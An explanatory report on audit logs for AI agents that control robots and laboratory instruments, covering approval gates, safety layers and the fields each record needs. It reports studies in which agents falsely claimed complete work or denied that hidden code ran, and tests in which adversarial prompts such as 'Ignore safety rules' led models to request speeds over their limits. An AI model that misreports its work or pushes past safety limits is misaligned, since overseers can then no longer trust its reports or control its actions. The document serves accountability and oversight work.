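# Audit logs of the commands AI agents give to robots: what to record, how long to keep it, and how investigators use it

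## What is an audit log of an agent's robot commands, and why keep one?

An audit log of an AI agent's robot commands records what the agent asked a machine to do, who or what allowed or refused the request, and what the machine then did, so that other people can later establish what happened. An agent here is a language model and the software that lets it choose actions and carry them out through tools. Agents now operate robot arms, mobile robots and laboratory instruments such as pipetting machines and microscopes, sometimes overnight with nobody in the room.

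An audit log connects the request made to an agent with the robot movement that followed. A command passes through several programs, and often past a person, before a motor turns, and each of these layers has only some of the information. If a technician finds a bent gripper, the motor controller's files may show a fast movement but not who asked for it, while the chat window shows a request in plain English with no speeds in it.

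### From the instruction to the motor

Suppose a technician asks an agent to move a sample plate from the shelf to the reader. The program that takes the instruction can record the words, the time and the user's account. It can't record positions or speeds, because the technician didn't give any.

An agent commands a robot by producing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its settings, such as a request to move the arm to a given position at 400 millimetres per second. Many agents send these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'* dates MCP's open-source release to November 2024. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has since given the protocol to the Linux Foundation, as it announced in *Donating the Model Context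 Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*.

The harness is the place to capture a tool call exactly as the agent produced it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the harness as all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next. This code also shortens the agent's history when it grows too long, which can destroy evidence.

A program then validates the tool call by comparing it with a safety policy, the set of limits and permissions in force at the time. If the call exceeds a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, the program may reject it, or it may lower the speed and pass on the altered command. The program can record the rule it applied and the result, but it has no measurement of the movement because the robot has not moved yet.

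Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe a working version at Duke University, where an agent writes control code for experiments on trapped ions (charged atoms and molecules that electric fields hold in place). Before a script reaches the equipment, a safety filter searches it for forbidden constructs, runs it on a simulator that lists every hardware operation the script would perform, and checks each frequency, voltage and pulse against the operator's limits for that device. The simulated light detector always returns a count of zero, so a script whose next step depends on a measurement could behave differently on the real equipment. The filter therefore tries to reject such scripts.

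Some commands also wait at an approval gate until a person allows them. The gate can record who decided, when, and about which request. At Duke, no call passes the filter without an authorization token, which is valid only for the exact contents of that call. The filter issues tokens after a clean simulation, but a human operator must authorize sensitive operations. The operator's token may allow repeated runs up to a quota, so one human decision can authorize many movements.

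The robot's controller then turns the command into timed signals for the motors. Many robots run on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a free collection of software whose programs exchange messages on named channels. Its recording tool, rosbag, saves timestamped messages from chosen channels to a file that engineers can replay later. A controller can record the command as it arrived and the joint positions and motor currents that followed. Unless an earlier layer passes down an identifier, these records do not link the movement to a person, an agent or an approval.

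The motors, the sensors and the emergency stop come last. The emergency stop is a button or circuit that halts the machine regardless of software commands. Agilent's *Emergency stops* describes an emergency stop on the BenchCel, a robot that handles sample plates. The robot stops, and a dialog box or a motor-disable message appears on the screen. The operator must then clear away any dropped labware and check the gripper's alignment. So a stop can come from outside the chain of commands, and the normal recovery from it changes the physical scene.

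Other equipment may be outside the chain entirely. The Duke filter writes every execution call and authorization decision to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no deletions. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs from a separate power supply that the agent cannot access. The filter receives no data from the oven, so the log would not show if it overheated.

### How an audit log differs from other records

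Robots and agents already generate large quantities of data, and an audit log draws on it. But engineers designed those records for other jobs.

| Record | Usual contents | Main use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry, including most rosbag files | Joint positions, speeds, forces, camera images | Control, maintenance, research | Who ordered a movement, and which commands never reached the robot |
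| Debugging trace | Prompts, tool calls and errors, in whatever detail the developers chose | Finding software faults | Whether the machine moved as ordered, and often who approved it |
| Vehicle-style crash recorder | Speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash | Reconstructing the crash | Earlier decisions, and mishaps that trip no crash sensor |
| Audit log | Commands, the decisions about them and their outcomes, with identifiers that link them | Later examination by other people | Anything that no layer recorded |

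Whether a record counts as an audit log depends more on how it is used than on its file format. A rosbag file that includes the command channel can serve as part of an audit log if something links each command to the decision that released it. Audit logs differ most clearly from telemetry when a command is refused. If a safety layer blocks a dangerous move, the arm stays where it was and telemetry shows only an idle robot, whereas an audit log records the refused command.

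Debugging traces come closer to an audit log because they hold the tool calls. However, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools often omit or poorly represent retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, runs into a policy block, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who saw only the final email could not tell whether the agent had worked properly or found a way round the rule. The same applies to a robot arm that reaches a forbidden position on its second try by another route.

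A crash recorder can miss the effects of a mistaken command. An arm that gently puts a plate in the wrong slot produces no jolt to trigger the recorder, and the command may be hours old by the time anyone notices the error.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Until recently few organisations had to think about these logs, because connecting an agent to physical equipment was slow, specialised work. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. MHS began as a collaboration with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Anthropic says it cuts the time needed to integrate a laboratory's devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. According to *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026), MHS launched on 27 August and works with other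 companies' models as well as Claude.

MHS is built around a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver offers two basic commands, "read" (to get a temperature, for example) and "write" (to set one). Users describe the device in ordinary language, including facts that code would not reveal, such as the weight of an arm. From this description, the driver generates a reference file of what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a robot arm, whose limits could be maximum speeds and permitted angles. The device side enforces the limits independently of the model, according to *Holding the Light* (2026) by QuEra, a quantum-computing company that took part in the early trials.

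Agents can reach a device through MCP, through a command line, or through code files that chain many driver commands together. A recorder attached only to the MCP connection would miss commands sent by command line, and might log a code file as one event even though the file moved several machines.

Among the early users of MHS, Genentech, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington have run laboratory work on it, and Universal Robots, Doosan Robotics and Tecan are testing it or adding support. Amazon Web Services is building it into Strands Robots, its library for connecting agents to robots. The Carnegie Mellon group also tested the system with six faults, including a missing plate, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. In this small sample, the system blocked every operation before any device moved, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the pilots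 by the technology company noze.

Anthropic writes that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning has limitations that "still require expert oversight". At Genentech, foam in protein samples caused errors that Claude mistook for a software bug, and researchers had to steer it towards recognising a physical failure. Without their guidance, noze reports, Claude tended to retry in the same well, which made more bubbles.

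Anthropic intends to make MHS open source after the preview. At the end of August, noze found neither a public specification nor an official repository. In late November, Anthropic's page still described a research preview, and no open release had appeared. The public descriptions from Anthropic, QuEra and Strands Agents' *Robots working together* do not require commands to be logged. The unpublished specification may require it, but outsiders cannot check. For now, a laboratory that wants an audit log should assume it must specify one itself.

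### What an investigator has to establish

After an incident, someone has to find out what was ordered, by whom, on whose authority, under which rules, and what moved.

The command behind a robot's action may be hard to locate when an agent wrote the program that issued it. QuEra had Claude develop a program that brings a laser back to its frequency when it drifts, and the program now runs without any AI. If it malfunctioned, there would be no tool call from that time to examine. The investigator would have to examine the version of the code in use and the sessions in which Claude wrote it.

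Finding out who gave the order can take similar work. The Duke agent hands tasks such as code generation to short-lived subagents, but only the Duke agent itself connects to the safety filter. So every script reaches the filter from the same caller, whichever subagent wrote it.

An audit log needs to record who or what authorized a command, as well as its author. An automatic check, a human approval and a human approval with a quota can all release the same command, but they assign responsibility differently. The log also needs to record when approval is missing. In QuEra's trials, noze reports, the agent often stopped to wait for human confirmation, and some experiments sat paused all night for a reason that instrument data alone would not have shown.

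An investigator needs the limits that the system applied to a command, which may differ from those in the current settings. The Duke filter stores its approval of each script that passes and skips the simulation when an identical script returns. If an operator tightens a limit and forgets to cancel the stored approval, the old script can still run under the old limit.

A command is also weak evidence of the movement itself. QuEra's laser can look locked when it has settled at the wrong frequency, so its program reports success only after checking the wavelength against an independent reference.

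Nian and colleagues ask similar questions about agents in general: what happened, in what context, whether the agent complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The answer on compliance can be that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record is not enough to decide. A single missing field can make compliance undecidable. For example, if the policy requires human approval above a certain speed and the log omits speeds, investigators can't tell from the other entries whether the agent broke it. The relevant actions Nian and colleagues list are software events, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, but with a robot, an investigator also has to show what physically happened.

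### Why the agent's own account cannot settle these questions

An agent's own account is easier to get than a log, but it may be wrong or incomplete. The agent has access only to what its tools return, so if a safety layer lowers a speed from 400 to 250 millimetres per second without notifying it, the agent will mistakenly report 400. It may also lack a full memory of earlier sessions. The Duke agent worked across many sessions and used text files to carry its goal, selected notes and record of progress between them. An agent like this, questioned a week later, would answer largely from notes it had chosen to keep.

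Agents also misreport work that is fully visible to them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their final responses with the record of what they had opened. The test was lenient, since one distinctive line from a file counted as opening it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the unopened files.

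The figure is lower in everyday use, but still high. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

A third experiment bears more directly on incidents. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examined agents in workspaces where a planted file replaces a software module, so that an ordinary command runs hidden code. In the 62 trials where the hidden code ran, agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports, although they had expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 trials. In some of the reports that did mention the problem, agents denied that the code had run, but independent logs showed that it had.

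None of these studies involved robots, and the rates may well differ for physical work. Outside checks do seem to reduce false reports of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found them in 3% of cases where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44–52% in other parts of the same benchmark. The tasks also differed, so verification may not explain the whole gap. The agent's report still belongs in the audit log, because it shows what the operator read and may have acted on.

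## Which events belong in the log?

An audit log needs to record every command an agent proposes, including commands that never reach a robot. It also needs to record each decision about a command, any change a safety layer makes to it, what the robot reports afterwards, and changes to the rules. Amazon's Strands Robots library is a useful main example because it is open source and its documentation describes both its approval gate and its log.

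### What Strands Robots records

Robots that use the library can join a mesh, a network on which they find each other and exchange messages without a central server. An agent reaches the mesh through a tool called `robot_mesh`. Strands Robots' *Security considerations* lists five `robot_mesh` actions that require a person's approval by default.

| Action | What it does | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
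| `tell` | Gives one robot an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the cube" | 30 a minute |
| `send` | Sends one robot a structured command | 30 a minute |
| `broadcast` | Sends a command to every robot on the network | 10 a minute |
| `stop` | Stops a robot's current task | None listed |
| `emergency_stop` | Stops every robot on the network | 3 a minute |

When the agent calls one of these actions, the library pauses the agent and asks an operator for approval. The command goes through only if the operator answers "y", "yes", "approve" or "approved". The answer travels separately from the agent's tool call, so the agent can't approve its own command by adding "approved" to it. An agent might try this if it picks up malicious instructions from text it reads, such as words in a camera image or the description of a downloaded model.

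According to Strands Robots' *Device Connect*, which documents a networking layer made by Arm, the library checks the rate limit, validates the command, and asks the operator for approval, in that order, before sending the command to a robot. Validation catches problems in the command's content, such as a duration outside the permitted range or a control model from an unapproved source.

Strands Robots writes all five kinds of command to a safety audit log. It also records approvals, declines (refusals by the operator) and rejections (refusals by software), with separate events for validation and rate-limit rejections. Strands Labs' *Strands Robots*, the project's overview, names the file `mesh_audit.jsonl`. By default, the file is stored in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, according to Strands Robots' *Installation*. The record of a command sent from a laptop to a robot across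 the room may therefore be on the laptop. Each operator is responsible for collecting and keeping the file.

A command must pass the rate limit and then validation before it reaches a person. If an investigator finds a request with no human decision, software most likely rejected it earlier, and the log should contain that rejection.

Declined commands don't count toward the rate limit, so an operator who keeps declining unnecessary emergency stops can still approve a real one. The log may therefore show ten emergency-stop requests in one minute even though the limit of three is working correctly. An investigator checking the limiter has to leave out the declined requests.

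### Gaps and changes in the documented list

The Strands Robots pages differ on which actions are gated. The Device Connect page lists a sixth, `rpc`, which the security page and the June 2026 overview omit.

The documentation is also inconsistent about the mesh. In August 2026, Strands Agents described the mesh as off by default, with users opting in for each robot, but in a September copy of its documentation, robots still joined automatically. An investigator therefore can't tell from the documentation whether a particular robot was on the network or whether a particular command needed approval. Each time the system starts, the log should record the software version and the settings in force.

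A larger gap is the commands that don't pass through `robot_mesh`. Strands Agents lists several other tools that can move hardware. The `Robot` tool drives a machine directly, `pose_tool` moves it to stored positions, `serial_tool` writes raw instructions to its servos, and `use_ros` sends commands to robots that run ROS 2. The documented list of audit events doesn't mention any of these tools. Strands Robots' *Multi-robot mesh* adds that the robot keeps working if the mesh fails. An agent could therefore control an arm for hours and leave little or nothing in the safety log.

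Withholding tools that the agent doesn't need reduces the number of command routes to log. Strands Robots also calls it the most effective protection against malicious instructions. Each remaining tool needs its own recorder, unless the driver they share has one that records commands from all of them.

Commands can also reach a device through a script that an agent wrote earlier, such as the laser-alignment script that Anthropic describes. Such a script can run without the model, so the log needs to record the start and end of each run, with the version of the code, and every device command in between.

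Remote control by a person produces too many commands to log one by one. By default, the Strands Labs library writes one audit event for every 100 updates. In its example, an operator moves one arm and a second arm copies it 50 times a second, so the log gets one event every two seconds. That is enough to show that a person was driving the arm, and telemetry can supply the details of the movement. A user can turn these events off by setting the interval to zero.

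### Separating a "no" from silence

In Strands Robots, an empty answer counts as a decline. This is a safe rule for controlling a robot, since nothing moves unless someone says yes, but it makes a log entry that reads "declined" harder to interpret. The operator may have looked at the command and refused it, pressed Enter by mistake, or typed "ok", which also counts as a decline because it isn't one of the four accepted answers. If the log keeps the exact answer, a reader can tell these cases apart.

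OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the documentation for an open-source platform that runs agents, describes a more detailed approach, with separate reason codes for a reviewer's refusal, an expired deadline, a run that ended early, a system restart, a request the system had no way to deliver, and an answer it couldn't interpret. The action does not go ahead in any of these cases, but they call for different responses. An expired deadline may mean that nobody was on duty, while a request with no delivery route points to a fault in the setup. After a reviewer's refusal, someone should ask why the agent proposed the command.

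Distinguishing requests the operator declined from those the operator never saw also protects the operator. Suppose an agent asks to retract an arm from a hot plate, the request never appears on anyone's screen, and the sample burns. If the log entry is "operator declined", investigators may blame someone who was never asked.

The log should also record approvals that no person gave. OpenClaw can allow some actions through automatic review or under a full-access policy, and these actions leave no operator record. An entry naming the policy that permitted the action would keep a reader from assuming that the record of a human decision was missing.

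### Emergency stops

An agent's emergency stop waits for approval like any other gated action. The robots keep moving while the operator decides, and a mobile robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second covers 10 metres if the operator takes 20 seconds to answer. There is still a case for requiring approval, because halting a whole fleet can spoil experiments or leave a robot holding something in an awkward place, and a misled agent could do it repeatedly.

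The log needs to record separately when the agent made the request, when the prompt appeared, and when the operator answered. With only one time, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent noticed the danger late, the prompt appeared late, or the operator was slow to answer. The log also needs to record when the robot came to rest, and that time has to come from the robot itself.

The log should also show where a stop came from. A program can call the mesh's emergency-stop function directly, and Strands Robots writes that call to an audit log too. But if an ordinary script calls the `robot_mesh` tool with no agent running, the library refuses the action because it has no operator to ask. If a technician relied on such a script in an emergency, nothing would stop, and the log entry for the refusal would explain why. Strands Robots also recommends a physical emergency stop, which may leave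 no entry unless the robot's controller reports it.

The log should cover restarts as carefully as emergency stops. Strands Labs' library requires a shared secret to release robots remotely from an emergency stop, and it enforces a 30-second wait after five failed attempts. Failed attempts should be logged too, because they may come from an intruder or from a hurried operator with the wrong code. In fleets connected through Amazon's cloud, the library filters out duplicate emergency stops within a 30-second window, so the cloud's records may show fewer stops than the robots' own.

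### Changes to the rules

Strands Robots has a setting that lets a user widen the approval gate, narrow it to chosen actions, or remove it with the value "none". The library logs a warning once if the gate is removed, but the documented list of audit events does not include changes to this setting.

Suppose a technician removes the approval gate at 9 a.m. to run a test and forgets to restore it. At 3 p.m. the agent broadcasts a command and two robots collide. The audit log shows the command but no approval, which could mean that the gate failed, the approval record was lost, or someone had turned the gate off. Investigators could tell which if the log had a 9 a.m. entry with the gate setting's old and new values and the name of the person who changed it. They could easily miss a one-time warning, which might be in a different file.

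Other settings change what a command can do or who can send it:

- **Authentication.** Without it, any device on the same network can command the robots. On the Device Connect route, Strands Robots accepts whatever identity a caller gives over an insecure connection, so the names in the log are only as good as this setting.
- **Access lists.** These determine which machines may command which robots. The library's default list lets any authenticated device publish to any channel.
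- **Calibration files.** These translate commands into joint positions. If someone swaps the file, the same command produces a different movement.
- **Approved sources for control models.** A new entry on this list can put unfamiliar software in charge of the arm.

Logs for purely digital agents already include some of these events. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, which documents a platform for networks of software agents, lists logins, access decisions and changes to resource sharing among the events the platform logs.

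### Why refused commands matter

An experiment with three robots shows how much information a log would lose if it left out refused commands. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that connects OpenClaw agents to robots running ROS 2. The layer checks each tool call against a safety policy and either allows or blocks it. This report calls a blocked call a validation rejection. The agent receives the reason for a rejection and can try again.

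For each step, ROSClaw's log holds an entry with six parts:

ℓₜ = (t, oₜ, uₜ, dₜ, rₜ, yₜ)

Here t is the step, oₜ is what the agent observed, uₜ is the tool call it proposed, dₜ is the decision (allow or block), rₜ is the reason, and yₜ is the outcome, which is empty if the layer blocked the call. If an agent asked a robot to drive at 1.5 metres per second when the limit was 1.0, the entry would contain the requested speed, the decision "block" and the limit the request exceeded, and the outcome would be empty.

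ROSClaw records the entry before the gate allows or blocks a command, so that blocked attempts are kept for later analysis. The outcome of an allowed command isn't known at that point, and log entries can't be edited, so a working system would probably need two linked entries, one for the request and one for the result. Recording the request first also preserves it if the software crashes before the result is logged.

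The researchers gave the agents 40 tasks: 20 structured ("Move forward 1 m"), 10 ambiguous ("Do a little dance") and 10 adversarial ("Ignore safety rules"). They ran all 40 on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, using four different models to choose the actions. They repeated each adversarial task ten times, so each model received 100 adversarial prompts. The totals in the third column below are calculated from the paper's averages per prompt.

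| Model | Adversarial prompts with at least one blocked call | Blocked calls in total | Median ratio of requested speed to the limit, where a call broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 100 | 18 | 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 of 100 | 32 | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 of 100 | 78 | 1.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 of 100 | 121 | 1.57 |

No action that broke the policy reached the robot, so a log of only executed commands would have shown all four models staying within the limits. The models differed only in the 249 blocked calls. On the other two robots, a four-legged Go2 and a humanoid G1, the models ranked in the same order, with rates from 12% to 54% on 50 prompts for each model on each robot.

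The perfect interception record shows that blocked commands stayed blocked, but it can't show that the policy caught everything it should have. Cardenas and colleagues counted an attempt as a violation only when the safety layer blocked it, so a dangerous call that the layer wrongly allowed would not have counted.

The researchers also used the log to work out why tasks failed. Malformed settings, such as text where a speed should be, accounted for 38% of Llama's failures and 8% of Claude's. In 26% of cases, mostly on the Go2 and G1, a model chose the wrong type of command. In 19% of failures overall, a model kept reissuing a blocked command unchanged; the figure was 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama.

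ROSClaw had no automatic way to break these retry loops, although its developers planned to limit retries. The loops are also a reason to log every attempt. If a log merges identical rejections to save space, it should at least keep their number and the times of the first and last. Otherwise investigators can't distinguish an agent that tried a forbidden movement once from one that tried it forty times.

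The log should also identify the instructions in use at the start of each session, so that an investigator who finds a run of rejections can tell whether the agent had been told about the limits. In a second comparison, the researchers ran GPT-5.2 with and without the numerical speed limits in its instructions, while the safety layer enforced them either way. Without the numbers, the share of adversarial prompts that led to a blocked call rose from 9% to 12%. In ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it rose from 14% to 22%. With 100 prompts in each condition, the smaller increase could easily be chance.

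ROSClaw has considerable limits. Its policy covers speeds and a list of permitted interfaces, with an optional guard against driving into obstacles. General collision avoidance and workspace limits need further layers, so a slow movement into someone's hand could pass as an allowed command. Ten trials per task are too few to distinguish similar models, and the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant. The models date from early 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones. The case for logging refusals doesn't depend on those rates, since even the best model in the test produced some.

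General-purpose agent logs may not be enough for this kind of analysis. OpenClaw, the platform ROSClaw runs on, keeps an activity ledger that records which tool ran and how it ended but, for privacy, omits the tool's settings. An investigator with only that ledger could not see what speed an agent had requested.

### Refusals that were mistakes

The safety layer can also make mistakes, so the log needs to explain its refusals well enough for someone to notice a wrong one. *AgentWall* (2026) tested a safety layer for agents on ordinary computers. The layer allows an action, denies it or asks a person, and its log records whether each of the 50 decisions in the test came from a policy or a rate limit. In one case, a broad rule overlapped with a more specific one, so the layer denied an action that it should have referred to a person. That error was on the cautious side, but with a robot even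 a cautious error can cause harm, for example by preventing an arm from retracting from a heater.

To find such an error, a reader needs to know which rule applied. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proposes a design in which a central program approves or refuses every proposed action and logs each refusal with the rule the action would have broken. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each request is acceptable until the other goes through. Two robot arms that share a workbench present the same problem. A movement that is safe by itself may be unsafe because of where the other arm is going, and the refusal will look arbitrary to anyone who sees only one arm's commands.

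### Altered commands

Some safety layers change a command instead of refusing it. A log whose only options are "allowed" and "blocked" can't record this accurately. If the command is marked "allowed", a reader will assume that the robot received what the agent requested.

*The accountability gap in ROS2*, a discussion on the Open Robotics forum, includes a sample record from a guard built by a developer posting as zc_Liu. The guard sits between a mobile robot's planner and its wheels. It compares the commanded motion with the measured motion, and slows the robot or brakes if the two stop matching. In the sample record, the planner commanded 0.8 metres per second and the guard passed on 0.0. The record also gives the action (brake and resynchronise), the main cause (wheel slip) and a score for the size of the mismatch (5.391).

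Without that record, the planner's log would show a request to drive and the telemetry would show a robot standing still. An investigator might suspect a dead motor, a lost message or an emergency stop, whereas with the record they would know to inspect the floor. The agent might also carry on as if the robot had moved.

Another participant, Geoff Biggs, objected that simple safeguards such as speed caps are designed that way because safety standards specify them. The person who started the thread accepted this for mobile robots in factories, but argued that a record matters where the limit depends on circumstances, such as the robot's location or load. This seems right. Anyone can work out afterwards how a fixed cap of 1.0 metre per second changed a request for 1.5, but if the cap depends on the load, they also need to know the load at that moment.

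A guard that adjusts speed many times a second could fill the log if every correction were recorded. A reasonable compromise is to record one entry when the intervention begins, with its cause, and another when it ends, with the largest change it made. Strands Labs, for example, limits the joint values that a remote operator can send to about 12.6 radians, or two full turns, in either direction. Without these entries, an operator whose movement exceeded the limit would have no explanation for why the arm stopped following.

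The tools in the forum discussion are at an early stage. Zc_Liu calls the guard a proof of concept. A similar recorder, Sentinel Ledger, records the requested command, the applied command and the rule responsible before forwarding anything, but so far it runs on a simulated conveyor. Participants also pointed out that a program can bypass any recorder placed between planner and wheels by sending commands straight to the wheels.

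### Handovers and gaps

When someone picks up a joystick while an agent's command is still running, the log has to show when control changed, or the agent may be blamed for the person's movement. Quaill, a checking program whose developer also posted in *The accountability gap in ROS2*, labels each moment of a recording as controlled by the software, an identified person, someone unknown, or nobody. In a test with real recording software and a simulated robot, it found all four handovers and could report, for example, that a particular operator had control from about 6 to 27 seconds into the run. Its developer was still looking for a recording of a real takeover.

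The log should also include the recorder's own starts, stops and failures. An hour without entries may mean that the robot was idle or that the recorder had crashed. OpenClaw can lose records when its queue fills up or its storage fails, and its documentation warns that "Absence of a row proves nothing". Regular entries showing that the recorder is working normally make a gap easier to interpret, but they don't prove that the log is complete.

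The following table lists these events. It includes some beyond those documented for Strands Robots or ROSClaw, and a small laboratory with one slow robot arm may not need to log them all. The most important are requests, decisions, alterations, outcomes and changes to the rules.

| Event | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Session started, with software version and instructions | What had the agent been told, including about limits? |
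| Command requested | What did the agent ask for, and when? |
| Command validated or rejected | Did the command satisfy the safety policy, and if not, which rule did it break? |
| Command rejected by a rate limit | Was the agent sending commands too often? |
| Approval prompt shown | Did a person have a chance to decide? |
| Approval or decline | Who decided, and what exactly did they answer? |
| Prompt closed without an answer | Did the deadline pass, did the run end, or did the request never arrive? |
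| Automatic approval | Which policy let the command through without a person? |
| Command altered | How did the command sent to the robot differ from the request, and why? |
| Command sent, and outcome reported | Did the command leave the software, and what came back? |
| Script started or ended | Which code issued the commands in between? |
| Emergency stop requested, applied or released | Who or what stopped the robot, and who allowed it to restart? |
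| Control handed over | Was the agent, a person or nobody in control? |
| Setting, permission or calibration changed | Which rules applied at the time, and who changed them? |
| Recorder started, stopped or failed | Does a gap mean that nothing happened, or that nothing was recorded? |
| Agent's report delivered | What did the operator read about the work? |

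## What should each record say?

A log entry that reads "command rejected, 14:02" shows that the safety layer refused a command, but not what the agent asked for, which limit applied or which robot would have moved. Each record needs enough fields for an investigator to answer those questions without help from the people involved, who may have forgotten or left.

### Identifying the command

Every record about a command should carry the same command ID, because the records come from different programs and may end up in different files. A retry needs a new ID and a field identifying the attempt it follows. For example, the safety layer might refuse an agent's request for 1.2 metres per second, and the agent might then request 0.9. If both requests had the same ID, a reader couldn't be sure which one a person later approved.

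Each record also needs the time of the event. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for AI agents, recommends millisecond precision. That precision suits robots, because an arm that moves 90 centimetres in a second moves less than a millimetre in a millisecond. Times rounded to the second may not show whether the arm started before or after someone pressed stop. Even precise times can put events in the wrong order if the clocks that recorded them disagree.

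If a command can expire, the record should include the deadline. RCAN, a draft protocol for addressing and commanding robots, gives every message a lifetime in milliseconds, where zero means the message never expires. A command without a deadline could wait in a queue for ten minutes and then start a robot arm while someone is reaching into the workspace.

The person who gave the instruction may not be the person who approved the movement, so the record needs a separate field for each. A login doesn't always identify a person. According to OpenClaw's *Audit records*, the platform doesn't infer a user from a device, a display name or a shared credential. Without better evidence, it marks the person as absent or unknown. A laboratory log should do the same, or it may name the owner of a shared computer for a command someone else gave.

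The agent and the model also need separate fields, because the model can change while the agent keeps its name. RCAN requires a robot's software to switch to a backup model when the main provider reports that a quota has run out. Its sample configuration replaces a Qwen model of about 7 billion parameters with a Llama model of about 3 billion. The operator gets an alert, but RCAN's required audit fields don't include the model, so an investigator could test the wrong one. Naming the model in every request is safer than naming it only at the start of a session.

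The robot field should identify the individual machine, the tool attached to it and the calibration file in use. Two arms of the same make with different grippers will reach different points given the same command.

### The exact command and the state of the robot

Every number in the command needs a unit. RCAN's sample script for a patrolling robot labels the distance in metres and the heading in degrees, but gives the speed as 0.5 with no unit. That could mean half a metre per second or half of the robot's top speed.

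A record that gives a position should also name its reference frame, the coordinate system in which the robot measures it. Suppose an agent tells an arm to move 20 centimetres along the z axis. In the frame of the arm's base, z usually points up, so the arm rises. In the frame of a gripper that is pointing down, z usually runs along the fingers, so the same command drives the gripper into the bench.

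Speeds need a similar note, because a command may set the speed of a joint or the speed of the tool at the end of the arm. For a single rotating joint, the two are related by

v = ωr

where v is the speed of the tool tip, ω is the joint's rotation in radians per second, and r is the distance from the joint's axis to the tip. At 1.5 radians per second, the tip moves at 0.6 metres per second if it is 0.4 metres from the axis, and at 1.2 if the arm stretches to 0.8 metres. A log that holds only the joint speed can't show whether the tip broke a limit of 1.0 metre per second. The reader also needs the arm's position.

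Each record of a decision should include the robot readings the decision relied on and when the sensors took them. RCAN recommends that software check the distance to the nearest obstacle before it sends a motor command, and stop the robot if the distance is below a set minimum. If the log holds only "obstacle check passed", a reader can't tell whether the bench was clear or the check used a camera image that was several seconds old. An entry such as "nearest obstacle 82 cm, measured 40 ms before the check" shows both the distance and how recent the reading was. The full stream of measurements can stay in the telemetry, and the record can link to it.

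An experiment on software agents, with no robots involved, suggests how much these inputs matter. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as an approval that the agent used again after the system had been restored to an earlier state. The researchers tried to trace each fault to the step that caused it. They found the right step in 98.3% of the faulty runs when the records had every proposed field, in 48.3% without the fields that link an action to the information behind it, and in 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. These figures probably overstate the fields' value, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault that the fields were designed to expose.

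### The decision and the approval

The record of a decision should give the version of the safety policy that the software applied, preferably as a digest, which is a short code that a program computes from the policy file. Even a small edit to the file changes the digest. A name such as "arm policy" isn't enough, because someone can edit the file and keep the name.

The record should then include the decision, the rule behind it and the values that the software compared. Sharif's format has nine codes for explaining a denial, such as a revoked agent or a missing permission. None of them covers speed, force or position, because the format is designed for software agents, and its worked example is a £500 payment. Users can add their own codes, but a code for "limit exceeded" doesn't include the limit's value. If the record includes "limit 1.0 m/s, requested 1.2 m/s", the reader doesn't have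 to look up the limit in an old copy of the policy.

When a person approves a command, the log should keep what was on their screen as well as their answer. An operator who saw only "Move plate to reader. Allow?" approved the task without seeing the speed, the path or a live camera image, so they had little chance to object to the details. Sharif's format has an optional field for a digest of the information the person received. Investigators can use the digest to confirm that a saved screenshot is the original, but they can't recreate a missing screenshot from it.

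*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a count of how many times the system has used each approval. When an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, one approval can release the same action several times, even if the system issues a new single-use token for each attempt. The count shows a reader whether a movement was the one the operator expected or a repeat.

The record of an outcome should include the result and the name of the component that reported it. "Success" from the program that sent the command may mean only that the robot's controller accepted the command, whereas the controller can report a measured final position. Every other record should also include the name of the component that wrote it. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the harness writes the records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

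### Why one command needs at least two records

As in ROSClaw, the software should record each request before the safety layer decides whether to allow it, so that the log includes refused commands and requests interrupted by a crash. A later record with the same command ID has to give the outcome.

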